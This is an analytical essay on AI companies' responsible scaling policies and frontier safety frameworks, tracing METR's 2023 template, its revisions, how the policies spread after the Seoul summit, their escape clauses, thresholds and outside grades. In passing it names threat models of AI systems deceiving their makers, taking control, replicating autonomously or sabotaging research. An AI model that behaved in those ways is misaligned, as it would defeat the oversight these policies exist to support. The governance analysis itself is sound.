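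Greenblatt replied that people should withhold full endorsement and keep up the pressure until Anthropic filled the gaps. He also thought a written policy would make it easier for employees to object or blow the whistle. Barnes worried that if only companies with a policy faced pressure, companies might learn to say and do as little as possible about safety. She asked critics of a particular RSP to name the prominent companies that had none and to say that having none was worse.

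Few of the proponents claimed that the policies were strong enough. In a reply to Campos, Hubinger agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient, but thought the real disagreement was over whether weak policies would make strong regulation easier or harder to pass. He believed that early successes build influence, and cited research on how US presidents gain standing by getting bills through Congress. He also thought governments were good at dealing with a reckless minority once most of an industry had adopted a standard.

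Campos expected companies to push for weak rules and policymakers to mistake them for strong ones, with too little time to correct the error before the risks grew. Christiano thought voluntary policies would help regulation, and said he would have "significant reservations" about them if he believed the opposite. He based his view partly on conversations with people who knew more about policy than he did. Neither side had much direct evidence. Findings about presidents and Congress may not apply well to companies that write their own rules and then lobby over the laws that might replace them.

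### The edit of October 26, 2023

METR revised its post a month after publishing it, following feedback from readers. Some had worried that people would take it to mean that RSPs were a good substitute for regulation, or that conditional pauses were a good substitute for an immediate global pause, if the world could achieve one reliably. The changes to the opening summary include these:

| Subject | Original wording | Revised wording |
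|---|---|---|
| What the policies can achieve | "one of the most promising paths forward for reducing risks of major catastrophes" | "voluntary commitments will be insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI" |
| Regulation | A long-term hope, with no warning that voluntary policies would fall short | "we don't intend them as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future" |
| The two opposed groups | "A pragmatic middle ground" | "Broad appeal" |
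| What adoption tells outsiders | That a developer "will in fact identify when it's too dangerous" to keep scaling | Something about a developer's "likelihood of identifying when it's too dangerous" |

METR also removed from its opening the aim of helping companies adopt policies that "aren't unduly burdensome". Some readers had disliked the phrase "middle ground" because it assumed that compromise was the best approach.

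The day before the edit, Campos had proposed that every RSP publication begin with a disclaimer that the policies were voluntary, that nobody could show they were sufficient, and that governments should not adopt them as public policy. METR's new paragraph covers some of this. METR did not name the readers it was responding to, and Campos posted his essay late on October 25, so earlier feedback probably mattered more. METR still hoped that voluntary policies would provide a starting point for regulation, an idea Campos rejected. Amodei took a similar position at the AI Safety Summit the following week, calling RSPs a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it.

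The criticism changed what METR claimed for the policies much more than what it asked of companies. The revised post has the same five components and still includes the escape clause. Five weeks after Anthropic's policy took effect, METR itself said that voluntary commitments would not be enough. For stronger opinions about a pause, METR pointed readers to personal comments by Christiano and Barnes, and noted that views within the group varied.

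### Was a pause ever the goal?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his 2026 retrospective, Karnofsky writes that the policies were originally meant to push companies to build safeguards urgently, provide a testbed for regulation, and build shared knowledge about the risks and how to reduce them. A substantial voluntary pause without regulation behind it, he writes, was never a core goal. He argues that a company's promise could be useful without being unbreakable, because the company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it had itself associated with safety.

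The first two goals match what METR wrote in 2023. His hope that voluntary policies would set a minimum for regulation also appears in *We're not ready*, so he did not invent it afterward. The escape clause also supports his account, since it excused companies from pausing alone. Christiano wrote in 2023 that the aim was to avoid ever reaching a situation that required a pause.

But in 2023 the proponents emphasized pauses much more than Karnofsky's list suggests. METR's template included a pause, possibly an indefinite one, in the planned response. Christiano listed a higher probability of a pause as one of the benefits of Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky himself called agreement on conditional pausing "extremely valuable".

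Hubinger told advocates of a pause to write their conditions for resuming development into RSPs. In his plan, governments would turn the companies' promises into law. Companies would then have to stop before building models that might be able to take control, unless they could show that they understood the models' inner workings well enough to rule out deception. In early 2025 a commenter under Hubinger's essay said that its title was wrong about voluntary policies but might be roughly right about policies backed by international regulation. Hubinger answered that regulation had always been the second step of his plan.

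Karnofsky's statement is therefore accurate if "voluntary" is read strictly. The proponents mostly expected long pauses to come through law, but they asked companies to promise pauses before any such law existed. They also wanted the promise to do more than embarrass companies that broke it. Even in its revised post, METR hoped that adopting an RSP would be a "strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would behave in a dangerous situation, and the signal is weak if the developer can abandon the promise when keeping it becomes burdensome.

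Karnofsky now thinks the escape clause was based on overestimates of how clearly evaluations would reveal danger and how willing policymakers would be to act on them. He would tone down its language about "unacceptably high" and "immediate" risk, but he still thinks responsible companies should not slow down alone when others won't. He also grants that Anthropic's policy made it easy to believe the company had committed to pausing unilaterally, and says Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

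## How far did the policies spread, and did the evaluators cause it?

On December 18, 2023, OpenAI became the second company to adopt a frontier safety policy when it released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) described the 27-page document, in which OpenAI proposed to grade its models on a matrix of dangers and risk levels. Google DeepMind became the third leading developer with such a policy when it released its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy took effect.

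The number of companies with safety policies grew most after a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. On May 21, 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would assess their models' risks and when they might decide not to deploy a model. Three of the sixteen already had such a document, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, a September 2024 paper, reported that the other thirteen intended to publish theirs by February 2025. That month the British government added four more signatories, which the regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

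The promises had mixed results. The table shows where the twenty signatories stood in December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list METR has kept since February 2025.

| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a policy before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Signed at Seoul and published afterward | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
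| Joined the commitments later and had a policy | Magic, Nvidia |
| Signed but had published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Published something METR did not count | IBM, Samsung |

The number of policies has held steady at twelve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a report comparing the companies' documents, counted twelve in its March edition, and METR counted twelve again in December. GovAI's March 2026 count, the latest available, was also twelve, including Anthropic's. Companies seem to have either published within a few weeks of the Seoul deadline or not published at all. Those with policies have kept revising them. Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, and Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its RSP by November, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

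The figure also depends on which documents one counts. METR includes Cohere, whose framework deals largely with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. It leaves out Samsung, which has published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, and IBM, which has summarized its existing practices.

### How a comparison can become a norm

In August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, METR published the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It compared the three existing policies and presented their shared features, with excerpts, as a fuller version of what the Seoul signatories had promised in general terms. Thirteen companies then had about six months to write a framework, and the report gave them three examples sorted by component.

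By December 2025 METR was comparing twelve policies on nine elements. These fit easily under the five headings of its 2023 template:

| Heading in the 2023 template | Element in the December 2025 report | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Protections | Security for model weights | 11 |
| Protections | Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Evaluation | Drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |
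| Evaluation | Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Response | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Accountability | Updating the policy | 12 |

The fit is partly a result of METR's method, because METR chose the categories after deciding in 2023 what a good policy should contain. Another observer might have sorted the same documents differently, for example by whether a company states how much risk it accepts, as Campos wanted.

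The elements that all twelve companies share would appear in almost any corporate safety policy. The distinctive part, the if-then commitment, is less common. Only six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) combine a capability threshold with conditions for halting both deployment and development. They are also the only ones with all nine elements. METR overgeneralizes in its summary when it writes that "the policies" establish conditions for halting, since its own table shows each kind of condition in only eight or nine of them.

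A comparison like this can become a norm without anyone requiring it. A company drafting its first policy treats the shared features as a checklist, because any omission will be visible in the next edition. As more policies include those features, the features look more standard to the next company and to regulators. This can happen without anyone having to show that the features are enough to prevent a catastrophe.

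Google DeepMind's documents show signs of this process. In 2024 the company cited METR's original post on RSPs as part of the background to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The corresponding footnote in the September 2025 version cites METR's list of company policies instead. Version 3.1 introduces the company's own commitments by stating the "core components of such Frameworks", as though what belongs in these documents were already settled.

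METR says that listing a policy is not an endorsement and that it hopes the list will encourage comparison and criticism. It also offers to help AI companies with their policies and provides example drafts, which it calls illustrative and not recommendations. These caveats are fair, but a company with little experience in the field has good reason to start from METR's drafts.

A norm drawn from existing practice is also limited by the quality of that practice. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve policies and estimated that a company adopting every peer's best practices would score only 54 percent.

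### Did METR cause the spread?

The clearest evidence outside Anthropic comes from G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. G42 says it built its framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". In its press release, it said the two groups' insights had helped shape its approach to governance and reducing risk. Like Anthropic, G42 had something to gain from naming respected outsiders, and the wording doesn't show who wrote which part. But there is little reason to doubt that they collaborated. SaferAI, which grades companies' policies, therefore helped write at least one of them.

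The Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework by December 2025. The contrast suggests that expert help made a difference to G42, but two cases are weak evidence, and G42 may have sought help because it already intended to publish.

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* acknowledged METR as one source among several, citing its 2023 post in a footnote alongside a British government paper and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote in its launch post that the framework built on the company's own research on evaluating dangerous capabilities and followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's name for these policies.

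The case for influence on OpenAI rests mostly on resemblance. The Federation of American Scientists found the Preparedness Framework structurally similar to ARC Evals' outline. Shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, OpenAI also included "autonomous replication and adaptation" among the risks it intended to track. This was ARC Evals' term, whereas the White House commitments of July had referred only to self-replication. OpenAI had worked with ARC Evals on the GPT-4 tests, so it probably took the term from there. But OpenAI did more than copy, since it also planned to track persuasion, which Anthropic's policy did not cover, and organized its framework around its own scorecard.

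The term "autonomous replication" did not last. OpenAI called the category "model autonomy" in its December framework and tracked AI self-improvement instead in the 2025 version. By then, Anthropic had also dropped replication from its main list of threats. Of the twelve companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025, updated that December), only Magic lists autonomous replication and adaptation by name as a threat. The element that the fewest companies adopted was drawing out a model's full capabilities, which is also where ARC Evals' contribution to Anthropic's policy is easiest to see. The general form of the policies therefore spread much further than the specific methods ARC Evals had worked on.

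Companies that METR names as partners tend to have fuller policies. METR has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon to pilot risk assessments. Four of those five have all nine elements in their policies, and Amazon lacks only a condition for halting development. G42, which METR helped with its policy text, also has all nine. Of the six companies that METR does not name as partners in either kind of work, only Microsoft has all nine. Working with METR may have led to fuller policies, but companies that already took safety seriously may have been both more willing to work with METR and more thorough on their own. The pilots may also have come after the policies.

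### Other explanations

GovAI writes that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Some also seem to have borrowed from other companies. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" closely resemble Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", and Microsoft grades capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, the scale OpenAI had used. Companies that copied Anthropic were also indirectly influenced by METR, which had advised on Anthropic's policy. But that influence depended on Anthropic's decision to go first, and a policy from a nonprofit alone might have found few imitators.

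**Pressure from governments.** Britain asked leading developers for their policies before the November 2023 summit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection AI published documents in response. In a policy paper, the UK government argued that publishing them would increase transparency and help companies share good practice. The commentary *On the UK Summit* called the request one of the summit's areas of "strong substance" and noted that even Meta had complied.

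These early documents were looser than the later policies. In August 2024, METR found detailed policies from only three of the Seoul signatories. Of the five companies the federation names, only Google DeepMind was among the three, and it had written a new framework in the meantime. So an official request was enough to get a document, but not reliably one with thresholds and conditions for stopping.

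The Seoul commitments worked better, perhaps because they were more specific and gave companies about nine months. Seven signatories that had no detailed policy in May 2024 had one by March 2025. The timing of these policies fits the government deadline much better than anything METR did. The summit may also have influenced when Google DeepMind published its framework. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss the framework in Seoul the week after publishing it.

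Government pressure was not wholly separate from the evaluators' work, however. In its 2023 post, METR cited a speech on responsible scaling by Donelan, the British technology secretary. The speech does not prove that ARC Evals had advised her, but it shows that the idea had reached the British government before the summit.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own reasons to write a safety policy. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI announced a Preparedness team under Aleksander Madry and asked how to build a "robust framework" for monitoring and protecting against dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind could draw on its own evaluation research. Both companies would probably have produced some policy on catastrophic risk without METR. It is harder to say whether they would have promised to stop under stated conditions. OpenAI announced its team after Anthropic had published its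 policy and ARC Evals had tested GPT-4, so the announcement cannot show what OpenAI would have done alone.

Barnes's earlier job at OpenAI may have made it easier for ideas to pass between OpenAI and ARC Evals. Karnofsky joined Anthropic too late to explain the spread, because by then the first three policies were public and other companies were close to the Seoul deadline. Neither career is evidence that anyone took a draft policy from one company to another.

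METR claims only to have prototyped an approach that many developers later built their policies on. The evidence supports this, and Amodei's 2023 remarks on where the idea came from support it independently. It would be much less accurate to say that most companies adopted policies because of METR. METR directly helped Anthropic and G42, and was probably one influence among others on OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For the companies that published around the Seoul deadline, governments seem to have been the more immediate cause, though they were asking for a type of document that METR and Anthropic had done much to define.

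### From company policies to law

METR's December 2025 report printed passages from two legal texts beside passages from the companies' policies. One is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Measure 4.1 of the code has signatories define tiers of risk by what a model can do, which amounts to setting capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one the model has not yet reached. The other text is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. GovAI also lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws that built on the companies' policies.

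SB 53 makes a company's published policy binding, but the company still writes the policy. The law's passage on thresholds does not set their level, name the safeguards a developer must install or require a pause when safeguards fall short. A company that promises less therefore has less to comply with, which strengthens the incentive that worried Habryka in 2023. The European measure also lets signatories choose the level of each tier, but at least one must be a tier their model has not yet passed. GovAI notes that Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so a promise in its RSP may not appear in that framework.

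The law also influences the policies. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, which oversees these rules, under a contract on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. In August 2025, METR released an updated *Example Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy for an imaginary developer. METR based it primarily on the EU code and secondarily on *Common Elements*, and placed it in the public domain so that any company could copy it.

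## How demanding were the adopted policies?

In their first policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave fairly specific answers to most of the questions in ARC Evals' five-part template. In later versions they dropped most of the fixed numbers and gave themselves more room to react to competitors, though Anthropic also promised to publish more of its reasoning.

As METR noted in 2024, all three companies had set conditions for stopping work. The terms differed considerably:

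| Component | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than with search engines and textbooks, or success on half of a list of autonomy tasks | Four risk levels, from low to critical, for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy | "Critical Capability Levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
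| Protections | Security against non-state thieves before training an ASL-3 model; expert red-teaming before release | Enough safeguards to bring the risk score down to "medium" before release | A ladder of security measures and a ladder of deployment measures |
| Evaluation | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Every twofold increase in effective compute | An aim of every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
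| Response | Pause training until the next level's containment measures are in place | No release above "medium" and no further development above "high", counting safeguards | A response plan, which could put development or release on hold |
| Accountability | Board approval for changes, after consulting an outside trust | An internal advisory group; the chief executive decides and the board can overrule; outside audits of results | Outside involvement still to be explored |

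A hundredfold increase in effective compute would bring six tests under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

Anthropic and OpenAI also differed in whether they counted safeguards when measuring a model's danger. Anthropic classified a model by its underlying abilities and ignored its trained refusals, because someone who stole the model could easily remove them. OpenAI decided whether a model could be released or developed further using a risk score that it assigned after accounting for safeguards. A model with dangerous knowledge and reliable refusals could therefore be sold as a "medium" risk, although OpenAI promised tighter security for it.

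Google DeepMind's first framework was the loosest of the three. It described two sets of increasingly strict protective measures but did not specify which measures each capability level required, and the company did not expect to have the framework fully working until early 2025.

### What Anthropic changed in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0 of the document, took effect on October 15, 2024. It loosened several of the rules described earlier:

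- Anthropic doubled the time between scheduled rounds of full testing from three months to six, and kept the fourfold compute trigger.
- It dropped the sixfold safety buffer because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to say how large a buffer should be.
- It no longer promised to spend 1 percent of training cost on drawing out a model's abilities. Testers were to match the resources of a realistic attacker.
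- It turned the threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint". Crossing it would prompt more tests and faster preparation, but would no longer trigger ASL-3 safeguards by itself.

Anthropic had already missed some of these requirements. In its first-year review, it reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that the tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests had also lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. The company judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk. Its explanation for the longer interval is reasonable, since a team that must test every three months has less time to improve its tests. But when a company relaxes a requirement it has missed, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so because of what it learned or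 because the looser requirement was more convenient.

Version 2.0 was stricter in other respects. Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. It had to test versions without safety training, so that refusals would not hide abilities. It also promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, to protect employees from retaliation for reporting violations, and to commission an outside review about once a year. The reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

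The burden of proof therefore rose while the standard became harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with the test results can see whether a model passed half of a list of tasks, but version 2.0 had the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a model was "sufficiently far" below a threshold. They also made the final decision wherever the policy was unintentionally ambiguous.

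In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. Habryka and Greenblatt had wondered in 2023 whether Anthropic would keep that promise for ASL-4. In version 2.1 of its policy, which made the change, Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states.

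Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy followed on May 14, 2025. It removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that weapons misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak that many people could use than from a stolen model. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the change eight days before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model.

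Anthropic kept its central promise through all of these revisions. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic gave up that promise in February 2026, arguing that a company that stopped alone might make the world less safe.

### The later versions side by side

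Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The plans are mostly less demanding than the recommendations, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. The next table compares version 3.0 with the policies OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025.

| Component | Anthropic, since February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
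|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research | "High" and "critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research |
| Protections | A company plan beside stricter recommendations for the industry | Safeguards before release at "high", and during development at "critical" | A recommended security level for each capability level |
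| Evaluation | A Risk Report every three to six months; no fixed interval for tests | Tests of new frontier models; no fixed compute multiple | Regular tests; no fixed compute multiple |
| Response | A promise to delay in two situations that depend on competitors | A halt to development at "critical" until the company has specified adequate safeguards | A response plan, which may put development or release on hold |
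| Accountability | Outside review of some Risk Reports | Outside testing where the company thinks it is warranted and feasible | Internal review, with an aim of telling governments about serious unmitigated risks |

All three companies gave up rules that an outsider could have checked using dates or compute estimates. OpenAI kept the clearest stopping rule, but it applies only at the "critical" level, which OpenAI set very high.

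Anthropic replaced some of its fixed rules with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals that it may revise. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one of these goals. In February 2026 the company set out to develop, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic reported that it met the goal on October 6, 2026. The date and test make this goal more precise than much of the policy. But the company chose it with "moderate confidence" that it could succeed, and missing it would not have stopped any model.

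Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made external review mandatory only when a Risk Report covers a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own officers, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether it has removed that much. The reviewer gets a nearly complete report and may publish disagreements. Version 3.2, from April 2026, lets the Trust request a review and requires it to approve the reviewer. ARC Evals' template asked for outside criticism, and Anthropic's 2026 policy is stronger on this point than its first.

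### One threshold under three policies

Automated AI research is the easiest threshold to compare across companies, because each company tied it to the pace of progress. Faster research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner and leave less time to prepare.

Under version 2.0, Anthropic's threshold would be met if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated that training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms had contributed a factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training had contributed a factor of 3. These multiply to about 35-fold growth a year, or roughly 1,200-fold over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

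The factor of 3 was an informal estimate. If the true figure were 2, growth would have been about 24-fold a year, and the threshold would fall to about 550. A company well short of the higher threshold could already be well past the lower one.

Anthropic kept the idea of two years' progress in one year in version 3.0 of its policy, but readers disagreed about what it meant. In April 2026 the company explained that it meant a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not a doubling of researchers' productivity. Productivity could double without the pace doubling, for instance if researchers worked twice as fast but had to wait for the same computers.

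OpenAI's 2025 policy has two levels. A model reaches "high" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "critical" if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains this for several months. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework gives a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of its first research threshold.

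Suppose AI systems doubled the pace of progress at each company. The companies would have to do the following:

- Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic would have needed at least ASL-3 security, and expected to need protection against theft by states. It would also have had to make a strong case about the risk of models pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Until the ASL-3 security was ready, it could not have trained models as capable as the one that crossed the threshold.
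- Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development that AI systems search for problems, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and a Risk Report with external review. It *recommends* that the industry meet RAND's fourth security level, which is meant to withstand most attacks by leading state hackers, but does not promise to reach it alone.
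- OpenAI would probably treat the model as "high" and require the matching security controls. It would not have to halt development, because a twofold acceleration is well short of fivefold.
- Google DeepMind would be expected to apply the third of its own security levels and to prepare a response plan, which might include a pause. It presents these security levels as recommendations for the whole field.

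All three companies would treat a doubling as a warning sign, but none would automatically stop work. Anthropic and Google DeepMind would respond with measures they regard as partly the industry's responsibility, while OpenAI's firm rule applies only in a much more extreme case.

Anthropic's threshold has also proved hard to apply. In February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two research thresholds, then defined as automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In November, Zinner reports, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the research-pace threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on its forecast.

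ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) leads with METR's finding that Anthropic now develops AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding does not settle whether the company has crossed the threshold, which compares the current pace with the average for 2018 to 2024 rather than with 2025.

### What the companies may do if a competitor goes first

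The clauses that let companies loosen their rules have changed more than any other part of their policies. Each row below gives the conditions for loosening the rules and what the company must then disclose.

| Text | When the company may loosen its rules | What it must do or disclose |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals' proposal, 2023 | Rivals' scaling poses an unacceptably high risk, and the company has exhausted other ways to prevent it | Tell employees, the board and the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe |
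| Anthropic, version 1.0, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Consult governments, and make the case in public as far as possible |
| Anthropic, version 2.0, 2024 | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |
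| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | No specific duty |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a "high" or "critical" system without comparable safeguards, and loosening would not meaningfully raise the overall risk | Announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, 2026 | Any case outside two situations in which it promises to delay | Say when its models pose significant risks, and explain any argument that rests on competitors |

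Anthropic's first clause was much narrower than the one ARC Evals had proposed. Anthropic could not have invoked it just because a commercial rival had weak safeguards. In a footnote, Anthropic also said that when it measured how much a model added to existing risk, it would not count other companies' language models as part of that existing risk. Otherwise, each company could have justified a dangerous model by pointing to the others' models.

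Version 2.0 allowed much of that reasoning. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a rival had already created most of the danger, because its own contribution would then be small. This put its clause closer to the one METR had suggested in 2023, but without the condition that the company first exhaust the alternatives. Anthropic announced the change in a footnote and left it out of the changelog's list of the most notable changes.

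OpenAI's clause is easier to trigger than Anthropic's first one, but it usefully requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to and to share information supporting that claim. A company with such a clause could still weaken its safeguards a great deal, in small steps, in response to a careless competitor. Google DeepMind made the broadest reservation, saying only that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

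The 2026 Anthropic text works the other way round from an escape clause. It does not state a general promise and then an exception. It makes two limited promises to delay, and leaves everything else to the company's discretion:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that meets the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
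- If it has strong evidence that *every* competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed their overall protection and delay until it can.

If Anthropic reaches the threshold with two rivals three months behind, one careful and one careless, the first promise may not apply because the rivals will soon catch up, and the second does not apply because one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no duty to wait, although this is the kind of race that most worried the critics of 2023. The same is true if it cannot tell how safe its rivals are, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to judge this.

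Mathur reports that Amodei thinks leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart. If so, the first promise will seldom apply for long. In practice, Anthropic has committed to wait only when waiting would do little harm to its competitive position or when all its rivals are careful too.

The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The policy contains no such rule, but the article describes the likely effect fairly well. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though any company can do that.

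Anthropic moved closer to ARC Evals' position on candor. Its 2026 policy requires it to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models pose similar ones. If it justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors, it must describe the competition, the benefits of continuing and its own efforts to secure regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve it. The wording allows a softer statement than the admission ARC Evals had proposed, but the policy requires a fuller public explanation than Anthropic's first policy did, or than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's does. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, still has the appendix on competitors.

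### What outside graders found

SaferAI, the French nonprofit that Campos founded, has rated the companies' policies since 2024. Its method follows his 2023 argument that AI companies should manage risk as other dangerous industries do. Its graders look for features such as a stated level of acceptable risk, measurable thresholds and evidence that safeguards will work.

SaferAI first rated the companies' policies on a scale from 0 to 5, and Anthropic led with 2.2. SaferAI lowered this to 1.9 after version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, mainly because Anthropic had replaced precise commitments with more general ones. Both scores date from October 2024, though some accounts attach them to the 2026 rewrite. By July 2025 SaferAI was grading in percentages, and gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%.

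*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 study that graded twelve policies on 65 criteria, also came from SaferAI researchers, so its similar results are not independent confirmation. Every company scored low, and the best earned about a third of the available points. Nearly every company failed to state in numbers how much risk it would accept, to say at what capability level it would pause development, and to look systematically for dangers it had not yet thought of.

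An earlier academic paper, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), proposed grades from A to F on seven criteria but did not grade the companies. The criteria include whether a policy would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could tell.

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training more powerful AI systems, publishes a broader assessment called the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades companies on their practices as well as their policies, in areas that include present-day harms, governance and openness. In July 2025 the panel gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. These grades can't show which company has the strictest safety policy, because a company can gain points for unrelated work.

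The graders rank Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI and both ahead of Google DeepMind, and they agree that even the leader is far from adequate. Their agreement is some evidence for these judgments, though it counts for less because the groups share many of the same concerns. The scores also depend heavily on how each grader weights the criteria. SaferAI values numerical risk limits and marks down nearly every company, while a grader who put more weight on published evidence would give Anthropic more credit for its Risk Reports.

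Most of these grades also concern what a company has written, which may differ from what it does. Anthropic lost points when it removed the sixfold buffer from its policy, but in at least one domain it had never designed its tests to establish that buffer, and its testing stayed much the same after the change. A grader working from public documents could not have known this until Anthropic disclosed it. A company with a vague policy may also have better security than one with a precise policy.

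Most of the reaction to the 2026 rewrite came from commentators who did not score it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and thought that Anthropic's ability to change the contents at any time made trust the central principle. He expected the most important parts to be the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the requirement that executives, the board and the trust give approval before big advances. In a companion post, he credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke any promise in practice, but argued that people had relied on the earlier promises in making important decisions. This complaint is about reliability as much as strictness, since a modest policy that a company keeps for ten years may be worth more than a severe one that it withdraws after two and a half.

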